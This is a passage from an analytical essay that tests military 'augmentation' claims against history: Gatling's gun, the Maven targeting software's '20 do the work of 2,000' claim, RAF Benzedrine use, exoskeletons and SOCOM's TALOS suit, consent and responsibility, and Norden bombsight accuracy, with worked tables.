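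Gatling's argument has some merit, because if disease kills a fixed share of the men in a camp, an army a hundredth the size will lose a hundredth as many to it. American Heritage groups him with inventors who hoped to make war too terrible to fight, but in his letter he argues that the gun would save lives by making armies smaller.

Gatling's argument also relies on an unstated premise, that a government with the gun would keep its total firepower the same and send the other ninety-nine men home. The gunner does not make that decision. Even if he controls his gun perfectly, so that the capacity and control premises both hold, his government may recruit as many men as before and arm them better. Gatling also did not discuss what would happen when the enemy bought the gun.

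### Gatling's motives

Historians give several accounts of why Gatling built the gun. Chinn (1951), in *The Machine Gun*, a history for the US Navy, reports that a Colonel Maxwell supposedly suggested a weapon for special purposes, and that Gatling designed one to defend buildings, causeways and bridges. Marcot, in *The Development of The Gatling Gun*, credits a friend, the future president Benjamin Harrison, with encouraging him to turn from farm machinery to weapons. Either account is compatible with the letter, but neither depends on a humanitarian motive.

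Gatling made different claims when he was selling the gun. In 1863 he offered it to France and sent endorsements that called it the most destructive engine of war ever invented. Chinn writes that when the French asked to buy one gun, Gatling refused but offered to sell them a hundred. He told President Lincoln that the gun was an act of Providence for putting down the rebellion, while a Union general was reporting that he belonged to a secret society of Confederate sympathisers. American Heritage accepts that report, but Marcot says nobody ever proved it.

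The labour-saving half of his claim appeared in the gun's advertising from early on. According to a sales sheet of about 1864, the gun needed only five to eight men and no infantry support. The humanitarian half comes from a letter he wrote thirteen years later, when he was selling guns to several governments. The letter was private, and he had nothing to sell to its recipient, Miss Lizzie Jarvis, which makes it slightly more credible. He may well have meant what he wrote, though he may also have tidied up the memory. His sincerity doesn't affect the argument, because he could have meant well and still been wrong about what armies would do.

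### What armies did with the gun

The guns had little effect at first. The Union army's chief of ordnance refused even to test the gun, and General Benjamin Butler bought a dozen without the chief's approval. Ammunition was one worry, and a British officer who watched an earlier hand-cranked gun, the Ager, thought no army could afford to supply a weapon that fired a hundred bullets a minute.

The US Army adopted the Gatling in August 1866 and ordered a hundred. According to Chinn, this followed trials in which the gun hit a target with more bullets than howitzers and cannon did with grapeshot. Officers disagreed about whether it should support the artillery or guard bridges and streets, but neither side saw it as an infantry weapon. The army was comparing it with other guns, so officers rarely discussed how many infantrymen it might replace.

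In colonial wars, a few men with Gatlings did the work of many. American Heritage reports that a single British gun killed 473 Zulus within minutes in 1879, and that 370 men with a few guns held Alexandria for four days in 1882 against thousands of rioters and Egyptian troops. In these cases, Gatling's reasoning held only for the side that owned the guns. An expedition that needs only a few hundred men is also easier for a government to order, a worry that critics later raised about drones.

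Armies facing an enemy with modern rifles added rapid-fire guns to their infantry. Theodore Roosevelt, who fought in Cuba in 1898, praised the Gatlings for working "alongside of the best troops". By then Hiram Maxim had built a gun that used its own recoil to load and fire, and all the major armies of the First World War used his principle. Those armies mobilised more than 60 million men. Conscription, railways and growing populations explain most of that number, but the machine gun had clearly not made large armies unnecessary. Millions of men died attacking positions defended by machine guns. American Heritage repeats an estimate that these guns caused 92 per cent of the war's casualties, which is hard to believe, since historians generally find that artillery caused the most.

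### A worked example

Suppose two armies, Blue and Red, each send 10,000 riflemen on a campaign. Disease kills one man in ten. Rifle fire kills one enemy for every twenty men shooting, so each side loses 1,000 men to disease and 500 to bullets. Now suppose a machine-gunner does the work of 100 riflemen and therefore kills five enemies.

| | Blue's dead | Red's dead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has machine guns | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
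| Blue sends 100 gunners and nobody else | at most 100 | 1,500 | at most 1,600 |
| Blue sends 10,000 men, 100 of them gunners | 1,500 | 1,995 | 3,495 |
| Both sides send 10,000 men, 100 of them gunners | 1,995 | 1,995 | 3,990 |

Gatling's letter describes the case in which Blue sends only its 100 gunners. They kill 500 of the enemy, as the riflemen did, and even if every gunner dies, Blue saves 1,400 lives. If Blue keeps its army at full size, its 100 gunners and 9,900 riflemen have the firepower of 19,900 riflemen. Red loses 995 men to bullets, and Blue saves none of its own men. When Red buys the gun too, both sides are worse off than they were with only rifles.

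The exact multiplier matters less than whether Blue sends its spare soldiers home. With a crew of eight for each gun, Blue would need 800 men instead of 100, and would still lose far fewer than 1,500. Keeping the spare soldiers in the field would be what economists call a rebound. People who buy a more efficient car, for example, may drive further and so burn some or all of the fuel they hoped to save.

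If both sides cut their armies to 100 gunners, at most 200 men would die, which is by far the best result for everyone. But neither general could safely cut first, since the other might give guns to all 10,000 of his men. A better gun could not solve that problem, but a treaty might.

A defender of the gun can fairly object that the example assumes the campaign lasts equally long with or without the gun. If Blue's extra firepower ends the fighting in half the time, total deaths when only Blue has the gun fall from 3,495 to about 1,750, well below the 3,000 who would have died without it. This is a good argument when only one side has the weapon, but it is much weaker once both do, because neither then has an advantage that would end the war early.

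### Twenty people and two thousand

The US military now has a labour-saving claim as large as Gatling's for its Maven Smart System, which helps soldiers choose targets and assign weapons to them. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported that the army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, while the earlier cell drew on more than 2,000 staff.

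Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one exercise. She gives no source for the comparison and does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets handled in an hour, the time from spotting a target to firing at it, or the share of targets that the cell identified correctly. She reasonably withheld details of a system still in use, but as a result outsiders cannot check the figure.

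The two cells also worked in different conditions. The corps achieved its result in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. In 2003 the Americans were at war, and a time-sensitive target team concentrated on finding Scud missiles and other high-priority moving targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File*. Most exercises can't reproduce how well an enemy crew hides its launcher when it expects to die if found.

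The figure of 20 also covers only the people in the cell. Probasco counts at least 21 companies that helped to develop the system, and her team saw company engineers working beside the soldiers, teaching them to use it and noting what frustrated them. Some of the labour had moved to people the comparison leaves out. But many units can use the same software, so only part of the work of writing it should be counted against one corps.

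The claim has changed as people have repeated it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates the achievement to 2022 and shortens the claim to "20 do the work of 2,000". *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024. Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* quotes an employee of Palantir, which builds most of the system, describing the 2,000 staff as "intelligence officers". Joe O'Callaghan, the colonel who led the work at the corps, has given a smaller figure for what may be a different task. He said that Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the manpower, according to a summary of The Economist by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. A tenfold saving would still be remarkable, and is probably the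 safer figure.

Drew Cukor, the first director of the Pentagon project that produced Maven, told an interviewer in March 2026 that before these tools, staff spent about 97 per cent of their time getting data together and 3 per cent analysing it. This resembles Licklider's complaint about his own working day, and it makes such a large saving believable. But if Cukor's rough percentages held for the cell of 2003, its 2,000 staff did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. Twenty people working at the same pace could do at most a third of that. To match the old cell, they would have to work faster, do less analysis, or let the software do part of the analysis as well as gather the data, in which case Maven partly replaces their judgment.

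### Where the saving went

An army that can do the same targeting with a hundredth of the labour can reduce its staff, check each target more carefully, or strike more targets.

None of these writers reports that a headquarters has sent people home. When Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco discuss using similar software to plan ammunition supply, they expect the army to move the people freed by the software into other military roles. That may be sensible, but it leaves the army the same size, as in the part of the example where Blue gains firepower but keeps the same number of soldiers.

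There is more evidence that the labour saved went into handling more targets rather than scrutinising each one. Probasco reports that army leaders want Maven to help units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 made them all, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, compared with two hours for a staff of 2,000. The goal does not specify a cell of 20, and some targets take only a moment to dismiss, but an army that wanted more scrutiny would be unlikely to set a goal in decisions per hour. CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States to strike over 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before.

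Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that artillery units with faster targeting will soon run out of ammunition unless the army speeds up supply too. The British officer who watched the Ager gun would have recognised this problem, which arises only if the units fire more than they used to.

Some armies wanted more targets from the start. In ChinaTalk's March 2026 podcast *Iran*, Shashank Joshi of The Economist relayed a colleague's account of Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon. The Israelis said they had run out of targets by about the thirtieth day and concluded that they needed a machine to produce more. Joshi objected that the number of targets struck measures effort, not whether the strikes are defeating the enemy.

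Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that planners could use the hours they save either to respond faster or, as a humanitarian would hope, to review their plans and consider alternatives. They also expect pressure to cut the time and people devoted to each decision, and fear that officers will check less because they assume the software has already done it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the military's early experiments with AI in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, though the system has changed a great deal since.

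Gatling proposed to keep men out of danger, but most of the 2,000 staff would have been at desks. If the army then strikes ten times as many targets, its error rate must fall to a tenth to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same. The enemy may also acquire systems of this kind, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that China is already experimenting with them.

### The case for doing more with fewer people

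Supporters can first object that the worked example counts an invader's death the same as a defender's. A small country under attack by a large one has no spare soldiers to send home, and it wants the extra firepower because it hopes to survive by using it. If its cause is just, the weapon's purpose is to hit more of the invader's guns and launchers.

Firepower can also let a small group deter a larger one without a fight. During the New York draft riots of 1863, staff at the New York Times armed themselves with rifles and set up three Gatling guns outside their building. The rioters stayed away, and according to Marcot the guns never fired a shot.

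The best humanitarian argument for targeting software is that it could prevent some of the mistakes that overworked staffs make. A speaker on the ChinaTalk podcast, who uses the pseudonym Tony Stark, remembered a training exercise at which his unit's intelligence officer had not slept for days and was hallucinating during his briefing. He thought that Maven solves this problem by taking over the dull work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe another danger, which is that planners for air strikes often work from separate copies of the same documents. If an officer moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a colleague with an old copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. A single list that updates for everyone could save the people inside, regardless of how many targets the army struck that day.

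A headquarters of 20 people is also easier to move and hide than one of 2,000, which matters against an enemy with long-range missiles. If the other 1,980 are somewhere safer, needing fewer staff does protect soldiers, much as Gatling hoped.

How much extra care an army gets from the software depends on what its commanders ask for. Probasco writes that General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the corps, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. A commander who also wanted extra care would record how many staff-hours went into each target his officers approved and how many of the software's suggestions they rejected.

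## Drugs, exoskeletons and powered suits

Long before software could take dull work away from tired officers, armies tried to make tired people last longer, with drugs and later with machines that help carry a load. Drugs and exoskeletons are good tests of the capacity premise because researchers can measure how far a drugged soldier marches, or how much oxygen a soldier uses in an exoskeleton, and compare the result with what the army hoped for.

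### Amphetamine in the Second World War

In August 1939 an Air Ministry planner, Group Captain Robert Saundby, asked the Royal Air Force's doctors for "a harmless stimulant" that would let aircrews work without rest for abnormally long periods. The doctors thought the most powerful candidate was amphetamine sulphate, sold as Benzedrine, which the Daily Express had praised for its "magical effects". The RAF forbade pilots to take the drug on duty in September 1939, then tested it for three years and approved it for aircrews under medical supervision in November 1942 (Pugh, 2016, *The Royal Air Force, Bomber Command and the use of Benzedrine Sulphate*).

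Frederick Bartlett, an expert on fatigue, summed up the early results in May 1941. Benzedrine did not improve performance, but it kept people awake and interested in their task, so they got worse more slowly as they tired. Roland Winfield, an RAF doctor, then studied crews in the air, including on twenty bombing sorties. He found that they were most prone to fatigue on the way home, once the excitement of the attack had worn off, and that Benzedrine helped keep them alert. In these single-blind trials, Winfield knew who had taken the drug but the airmen did not, so his expectations may have affected what he noticed.

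Tests of ordinary military tasks were less encouraging. *Attention to Amphetamines*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes a Canadian study in which soldiers who took amphetamine showed more exuberance but did no better on long marches or obstacle courses than soldiers who did not. *Blood, Meth, and Tears* (Racine, 2019), an undergraduate essay that relies on historians' accounts, reports that the US Navy found that Marines who took Benzedrine had higher morale but shot no better.

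RAF crews had taken another stimulant, caffeine citrate, since the start of the war. Winfield reported that it often had little effect, and Pugh cites wartime evidence that Benzedrine was stronger. But the Pathfinders, an elite force that marked targets for other bombers, still preferred caffeine. According to Racine, Andrew Ivy, who studied Benzedrine for the American military, thought that in some cases nobody had shown it to be better than caffeine. In 1941 Ivy also advised against giving Benzedrine to tired people, or to anxious people operating advanced equipment, and most bomber crews were both tired and anxious.

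Historians disagree about why the Allies adopted amphetamine. Nicolas Rasmussen, in *Medical science and the military* (2011), argues that the trials never gave solid grounds for approving it and came too late to be decisive. In his view, British and American officers wanted the drug because they judged that it made men more confident and aggressive. Some officers overstated the science. According to the NZ Herald, Brigadier Quentin Wallace authorised "pep tablets" for a British armoured corps in North Africa in October 1942 and wrote that experiments had "definitely proved" they would be a powerful weapon.

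Pugh rejects this explanation for the RAF. Its senior doctors and commanders worried about the drug's effect on mood, and veterans remembered "wakey-wakey" pills almost entirely as a way to stay awake. Seventy-year-old memories of a feeling are weak evidence, but the RAF's papers support Pugh, and he is probably right about its official reasons. Rasmussen's claim covers two countries and several services, so it could still be true of the other services.

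The RAF had created part of the need for Benzedrine. From April 1942 its heavy bombers flew without a second pilot because the RAF could not train enough pilots, and one man usually had to fly the whole way without relief. Two years earlier, a medical officer had warned that regular use of the drug would show that a man was being "repeatedly asked to do too much". The vice chief of the air staff compared its use to whipping a tired horse, a few months before the Air Council approved it. As with Gatling's gun, the person who gained the extra capacity did not decide how it would be used.

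Benzedrine's effect on judgment is a more serious problem for the augmentation argument than its modest effect on performance. In 1942 the Medical Research Council advised the army not to give the drug to anyone "required to make important decisions". The RAF's research committee inferred that gunners could take it but pilots and navigators could not. Winfield thought it suitable for the whole crew, and pilots later used it. In a 1943 pamphlet on fatigue, the Air Ministry warned airmen that they might feel "on top of things" while "making all sorts of mistakes". A pilot in that state still controls the aircraft but is worse at noticing when he is flying badly.

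Later research is more favourable to stimulants when people have gone without sleep for a very long time. *Fatigue in Aviation*, a review of the field, reports that 65 per cent of American pilots in the 1991 Gulf War used dextroamphetamine, a close relative of Benzedrine, and that about 60 per cent considered it beneficial or essential. Their opinion alone would be weak evidence, given the Air Ministry's warning, but the review also cites tests in simulators and real aircraft in which pilots flew better with the drug. Its effects are clearest after 20 to 29 hours awake. The capacity premise is therefore true of a pilot who must fly after a night without sleep, although letting him sleep might have been better.

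### What an exoskeleton costs its wearer

An exoskeleton is a frame worn over the limbs that supports a load or adds force to the wearer's movements. General Electric built the first military one, called Hardiman, in the 1960s. It weighed about 680 kilograms, and its designers hoped it would let a person lift about the same weight. They got one arm to work, but the complete machine moved so violently under power that nobody ever ran it with a person inside. After nearly sixty years of military investment, no country seems close to an Iron Man suit, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site.

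One difficulty is that an exoskeleton must save its wearer more energy than wearing it uses. *A Simple Exoskeleton That Assists Plantarflexion Can Reduce the Metabolic Cost* (Malcolm, Derave and colleagues, 2013) measured both for a device that helps the ankle push off. Young women walked on a treadmill with compressed-air artificial muscles attached to their ankles. A computer tracked each stride through switches under their heels and triggered the muscles at one of five moments. The best moment was just before the opposite heel landed, when a push helps move the body onto the next leg.

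With that timing, the women used 17 per cent less energy than when they wore the device without power, but only 6 per cent less than when they walked in running shoes. About 70 per cent of the energy saved by powering the device therefore only offset the extra effort of wearing it. The researchers estimated that the remaining saving would let someone walk 0.05 metres per second faster, or about 180 metres further in an hour.

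Even this small gain depended on an air supply that the women did not carry. Malcolm and colleagues noted that portable exoskeletons of the time increased the energy used in walking by 10 to 60 per cent. In 2014, however, Luke Mooney, Elliott Rouse and Hugh Herr of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that a battery-powered ankle device reduced the energy used in walking with a 23-kilogram vest by about 8 per cent. That would be welcome on a long march, but the device falls far short of a suit that carries heavy armour for its wearer.

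Soldiers also have to do more than walk. The writer on The Cove asks whether a medic could get a tourniquet onto a wounded man in a powered suit, and what would happen if the wearer fell into water. When the battery runs out, the soldier has to carry the suit. Short raids would avoid that problem, but fatigue matters less on them. The writer expects exoskeletons to be more useful in support jobs that involve lifting all day away from combat, and wonders whether an army that wants its soldiers to be more like robots should use robots instead.

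### The rise and end of TALOS

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) announced its own Iron Man suit in 2013, three years before Work used the comparison. The Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit (TALOS) was for the first soldier through the door of a defended building. In its 2016 summary, *TALOS Overview*, SOCOM promised a prototype by August 2018.

According to slides SOCOM presented in 2019, its engineers wanted armour over much more of the body and a powered exoskeleton to bear the weight while allowing "near unconstrained movement". They also wanted an undergarment to monitor and cool the wearer, and a helmet display combining sensor readings with intelligence. They hoped to shorten the time a soldier took to engage a target. The programme therefore included both the suit and the software assistant from the beginning.

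SOCOM missed its deadline. Keller (2019), in *SOCOM’s Iron Man suit is officially dead*, quotes a spokesman, Phillip Chitty, who blamed "complex subsystem interdependencies". In any such suit, more armour needs a stronger exoskeleton, which needs a larger battery, which adds to the weight the exoskeleton must carry. Chitty said that the prototype was not suitable for close combat, that the command did not intend to field it, and that the full-body exoskeleton was not mature enough for special forces. Without an exoskeleton, the soldier would have to carry the weight of the other parts.

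The project had cost about $80 million. General Richard Clarke, who commanded SOCOM, called it "a moonshot, but a moonshot that was worthy of taking", according to Breaking Defense's *SOCOM’s Iron Man Must Die, So Iron Man Spinoffs Might Live*. His staff planned to spend about $16 million more on testing over a dozen technologies from the suit. The system for steadying small arms was already mature, but the powered knees and ankles needed further work.

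The most useful product was ordinary armour made of lighter material, which needed no exoskeleton. It covered 44 per cent of the body, compared with 19 per cent for the existing plates, and weighed no more. Special units were already wearing it in 2019. Colonel Joel Babbitt claimed that it prevented "double the amount of fragmentation wounds". If fragments hit the body evenly and armour stops every one that strikes it, the new armour stops more than twice as many. But the number that reach the soldier falls by slightly less than a third, from 81 in every hundred to 56, which is still an excellent result.

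The task force also developed a shirt that tracks heart rate and body temperature, which an army special forces commander offered to buy. Favaro and Schwarz, writing for the Arms Control Association, suggest that such sensors could identify nuclear missile crews who show signs of exhaustion and need a break. This would be a better response to fatigue than Benzedrine, which helped people ignore their limits, because it would help commanders see when their crews needed rest.

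Casey, Pattyn and colleagues (2025), in *Human augmentation to deliver an enhanced and resilient people capability for Defence*, a review by military researchers, offer a way to avoid another TALOS. Their example of a badly written requirement is that infantry need an exoskeleton, because it names a solution before anyone has defined the task. SOCOM's programme also had its solution, a suit, in its name. The review would instead ask for soldiers who can march a long way with the equipment for an observation post and then live in the field for five days without resupply, while keeping the risk of injury down. Lighter equipment or a vehicle might meet that need.

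### From armour to "cognitive overmatch"

SOCOM gave the task force that had built TALOS a new project, the Hyper-Enabled Operator. Chitty said its main effort "is shifting to the cognitive domain". Soldiers would draw on cloud computing through secure links and see the results on a helmet display. They would take only the equipment a mission needed, and users might include pilots and divers as well as soldiers kicking in doors. Clarke said the purpose was to get the right information to the right person at the right time.

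In its slides, SOCOM called the goal "cognitive overmatch", which it defined as the ability to dominate a situation "by making informed decisions faster than the opponent". The task force, which had begun by trying to stop bullets, was now trying to speed up decisions. The case for protecting the first soldier through a door does not support this new aim, because deciding faster may save him but may also lead to the death of someone who would have been spared if the decision had taken longer.

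SOCOM also wrote that technology should "asymptotically drive the OODA Loop to zero". OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act, the cycle that the American fighter pilot John Boyd used to describe combat. Taken literally, SOCOM's goal would leave no time to decide. Read more generously, it means that software would shorten the observing and orienting, leaving the soldier more time for judgment. SOCOM's other stated aims, to reduce cognitive load and improve situational awareness, fit this reading. But SOCOM defines success as being faster than the opponent. If the opponent buys similar software, soldiers on both sides will have to use the time they saved to keep up.

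Failure is also harder to detect in a decision aid than in a suit. A bad exoskeleton soon tires its wearer, but someone using a bad display may feel well informed, much as an airman on Benzedrine could feel in control. To find out whether a display helps, an army would have to test soldiers on problems with known answers, with and without the display, and measure both their accuracy and their speed.

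Arms companies now sell the idea in terms that go beyond SOCOM's. In October 2025 the American company Anduril announced EagleEye, a family of AI-equipped helmets and glasses that lay maps, the positions of friendly troops and sensor data over what the wearer sees. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, presented it as a new teammate rather than a new tool. A map in front of the wearer's eyes is an extension, because he still works out what to do, whereas a teammate does some of the thinking. If Luckey's description is accurate, it weakens the claim that the wearer supplies all the judgment.

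### Where to draw the line

At a December 2016 event summarised in Brookings' *Technology and the “Third Offset” foster innovation*, Work distinguished "assisted" human operations, such as the use of exoskeletons, from "enhanced" ones, which involve genetically modifying soldiers. He said the United States was not pursuing such enhancement, though its competitors might.

Work's distinction makes enhancement very narrow and assistance very broad. His definition of enhancement excludes stimulants, which change how a soldier's body and mind function and which American pilots had used for decades. Yet he said that missile defence, robots and unmanned systems could count as assisted operations, although a robot may help an army without helping any particular soldier do anything. The distinction would reassure someone who feared gene editing, but it can't be used to determine whether a person or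 a machine is making the judgment.

The French ministry's line, which accepts worn equipment and resists invasive change, has a sounder basis, because a soldier can hand in his armour when he leaves the army but may have to live with an implant. Favaro and Schwarz ask whether an enhanced soldier could ever really go off duty. Casey and colleagues argue that hunger, pain and fear are signals that protect a person, so suppressing them can do harm. In their view, no drug has purely physical effects. The steroids that build muscle, for example, can also make people aggressive.

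The political theorist Jean-François Caron, in *Conceptual clarifications* (2025), separates technologies that restore a person's capacities from those that increase them. He finds restoration easier to justify but thinks it a mistake to condemn increases automatically. Soldiers with increased capacities may be harder to kill but are not invulnerable, so they still meet the condition of mutual danger that Kahn and Kaempf set for killing in war.

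Bartlett found that Benzedrine restored capacity rather than increasing it, which puts it on the side of Caron's line that is easier to justify. But it could also keep a man from noticing his own mistakes. A drug that only brings a tired person back to normal can therefore still impair the judgment that the control premise depends on.

### Consent under orders

The wartime RAF let its airmen decide whether to take Benzedrine. Several veterans told Pugh that it was always their own decision, and some never took it. He concludes that in many respects the RAF had an ethical policy that let crews make an informed choice. The choice seems to have been free, but calling it informed is too generous. The main safeguard was meant to be a trial dose on the ground, so that each man would learn how the drug affected him, but Pugh found no sign that these trials took place. Some medical officers had 2,000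 people to look after. Miles Tripp, a bomb-aimer, recalled that one could simply ask for a pill or two after every briefing.

Casey and colleagues want the same safeguard today, arguing that armies do not send people into combat with weapons they have never used. They also want doctors to control the supply, and to record the effects so that anyone harmed by a drug can get fair compensation.

Even a well-informed soldier may not be free to refuse. Favaro and Schwarz point to pressure from superiors and comrades, which is worse for conscripts. The US Air Force described its stimulants as voluntary in the early 2000s, but its consent form stated that a commander could find pilots who declined them unfit to fly a mission that required the drug. A pilot who refused could therefore lose the mission and perhaps some of his standing in the squadron.

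### Whether an enhanced soldier is less responsible

In April 2002, an American pilot, Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian troops who were training at night in Afghanistan and killed four of them. He had taken dextroamphetamine, and his lawyers argued that it could have impaired his judgment. The Air Force did not accept this as an excuse. It reprimanded him and took part of his pay.

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, intoxication excuses a person only if it destroyed his ability to understand that his conduct was unlawful or to control it. Overconfidence caused by a drug falls well short of that standard. Even a person who meets it is not excused if he chose to become intoxicated while ignoring the risk that he would commit a crime. But a soldier who took a pill on orders did not choose intoxication in the ordinary sense, and it would be unfair to treat him like a man who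 got drunk before a patrol.

Casey and colleagues ask armies to settle how an augmentation affects individual and organisational accountability before they use it. They trace later work on the subject to a 2013 framework by Patrick Lin, Keith Abney and Maxwell Mehlman, which included the accountability of superiors among its conditions. This approach divides responsibility sensibly, because the commander answers for the foreseeable effects of a drug he told others to take, and the soldier answers for what he could still understand and control.

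An enhancement that works could increase its user's responsibility. A sentry who misses an intruder after thirty hours awake has a good excuse, and a pill that restored his attention would remove much of that excuse. A drug or device that makes him faster and more confident but no more accurate is a difficult case, because observers will expect more of him than he can deliver.

### A decision aid that nobody can do without

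A headset or a targeting program stays outside the body, so worries about addiction, lasting illness and life after the army mostly do not apply. Its user can also, at least in principle, examine a recommendation, which is impossible with the extra confidence a pill gives. Favaro and Schwarz describe an implant that would remove this advantage by sending a computer's advice directly to an officer's brain, where he might not be able to tell it from his own judgment. A display in front of the eyes is much safer in this respect, as long as its wearer has time to question what it shows.

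The ability to switch software off is less useful than it seems. An airman who refused Benzedrine could still fly, and many did. But if a cell of 20 people relies on Maven to do the work of a far larger staff, an officer who switches it off cannot do that work by hand. Consent rules would not help him much, because they protect the person who consents, and here the danger is mostly to the people he might target. He needs to be able to reject a recommendation without falling hopelessly behind, and that depends on the pace and staffing his superiors choose.

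The trial dose is a better model for using the software than the consent form. Each officer could practise on old cases with and without the software until he and his commander knew which kinds of error it led him into. The RAF's experience suggests that a busy headquarters would soon skip this unless somebody had the time and authority to insist on it. To make switching the software off a real option, an army would also have to keep paying enough trained staff to work without it, including those it had hoped the software would replace.

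## Better aim and the promise of fewer civilian deaths

Armies issued armour and stimulants mainly for the sake of their own soldiers. People who promote more accurate weapons promise that civilians near the target will benefit too. In this version of the augmentation argument, the device improves its user's ability to hit military targets without harming anyone else. The Norden bombsight, which American bombers carried in the Second World War, became famous because of that promise. At the end of the war, the US government measured the bombers' accuracy.

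### How the Norden bombsight worked

A falling bomb keeps moving forward with the speed of the aircraft, so the crew must release it well before they reach the target. Correll (2008), in *Daylight Precision Bombing*, repeats the historian Stephen McFarland's example of a B-17 bomber flying at 160 miles per hour and 23,000 feet, which had to release its bomb 8,875 feet (2.7 kilometres) short of the target. The bomb then fell for 38 seconds. If the crew misjudged the speed by two miles per hour and the height by 25 feet, the point of impact moved by 115 feet.

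Carl Norden, a Dutch engineer working in the United States, built a sight that did the calculation. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Norden M-9 Bombsight*, the bombardier entered the wind direction, airspeed and altitude into an analogue computer. He then found the target through a telescope kept steady by a gyroscope, corrected for drift and fixed the crosshairs on the target. The sight calculated the release point and steered the aircraft there through a link to the autopilot. O'Mara's *Rise of the War Machines* treats the crew, the sight and the autopilot as an early human-machine team that shared mental as well as physical control. The machines substituted for the crew at arithmetic and steering, but the bombardier still decided where to put the crosshairs, so over the whole bombing run the sight was an extension of him.

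### What the Bombing Survey measured

American airmen of the 1930s liked to claim they could drop a bomb into a pickle barrel from high altitude. In 1940 the president of Norden's company, Theodore Barth, said that a 15-foot square was not "a very difficult target to hit" from 30,000 feet. That year the average Army bombardier missed by 400 feet in practice from 15,000 feet. Students had to do slightly better to go on to combat training, with an average miss of no more than 230 feet from 12,000 feet, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Bombing as a Manpower Problem*.

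The officers who planned the air war relied on estimates of bombing accuracy rather than the slogan. Correll reports that they gave a heavy bomber at 20,000 feet a 1.2 per cent chance of hitting a 100-foot square, and thought they would need about 220 bombers to be 90 per cent sure of destroying a target that size. A later plan, *AWPD 42 Tab C*, assumed an average error of 1,000 feet from the same height.

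The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) defined the target area as a circle with a radius of 1,000 feet (305 metres) around the aiming point. Only about 20 per cent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell inside it, though the monthly figure peaked at 70 per cent in February 1945. The definition was generous, since the circle covers 29 hectares, or about forty football pitches, and the standard 500-pound bomb was lethal only within 60 to 90 feet. If the bombs that counted as hits had spread evenly over the circle, fewer than one in a hundred would have landed within 90 feet of the aiming point.

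Other figures also fall far short of pickle-barrel accuracy, though they differ, probably because they cover different missions and periods. Correll gives 31.8 per cent for the Eighth Air Force, which flew from England, with a range from 16 per cent in 1943 to as much as 60 per cent by 1945. Hull, in a review of McFarland's book on the subject, cites a 1944 study that found only 7 per cent.

Most of the reasons had little to do with the sight. Before the war, the best bombardiers had practised in good weather on huge bull's-eyes painted on the ground. Over Germany, cloud, fog, smoke screens and factory haze hid the targets. German fighters forced the bombers into tight defensive formations that could not manoeuvre freely. Their bombs fell in a pattern larger than most factories, and those that missed landed on neighbouring plants, houses or fields. Anti-aircraft fire made crews hurry, and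 the air force had cut their training short.

Colonel Curtis LeMay improved bombing accuracy by choosing the best bombardiers as leads and having every aircraft in a formation drop its bombs when the lead bombardier did. On those missions the bombsight extended one man's aim, and the other crews copied him, including his mistakes. By 1945 the Eighth Air Force was also flying much lower, because American fighters had virtually destroyed the Luftwaffe.

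McFarland, in *America's Pursuit of Precision Bombing, 1910-1945*, judges the Norden the best bombsight of its day. But according to Hull, he regards its achievements as mythology and thinks inaccuracy helped turn the air force against cities. Over Japan, high winds carried the new B-29 bombers across their targets too fast for the sight to compensate. Their crews could not hit factories from high altitude, so they bombed cities, which they could hit. LeMay's fire raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed some 84,000 people.

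The bombardier over Hiroshima used a Norden sight to aim at a bridge from 30,700 feet. The bomb exploded 800 feet from the bridge, measured along the ground, which was a hit by the Survey's definition. Good aim spares civilians only when the commander has chosen a target away from them and a weapon whose blast is too small to reach them.

### Accuracy and identification

A defender of precision can reply that the promise was only made too early. Correll writes that by the 1990s the US Air Force could place bombs within 10 feet of the aiming point. Markham and Schmitt (2013), in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*, trace the change to the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War, which let a single aircraft destroy a target in one attack. Later the Americans fitted ordinary bombs with a $22,000 guidance kit. Half of these bombs land within 20 feet of the aiming point, from as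 far as 15 miles away. Guided weapons made up 8.8 per cent of American attacks in the Gulf War of 1991 and 68 per cent in the first phase of the 2003 Iraq war.

As bombs became more accurate, mistakes in choosing targets became more important. Markham and Schmitt define accuracy as a weapon's capacity to strike a chosen point. Their definition of precision also includes finding and identifying the right target and checking the result afterwards. Early in the war in Afghanistan, American aircraft twice bombed Red Cross warehouses. The weapons landed where the crews aimed them, but the crews were aiming at the wrong target. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

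Suppose a weapon hits what its user aims at 95 per cent of the time, and the user identifies the target correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, 76 per cent of strikes (0.95 × 0.80) hit a correctly identified target. The table shows how the results of 100 strikes change when either number improves.

| | Correct target, hit | Correct target, missed | Wrong target, hit | Wrong target, missed |
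|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accuracy, 80% identification | 76 | 4 | 19 | 1 |
| 99% accuracy, 80% identification | 79.2 | 0.8 | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| 95% accuracy, 90% identification | 85.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

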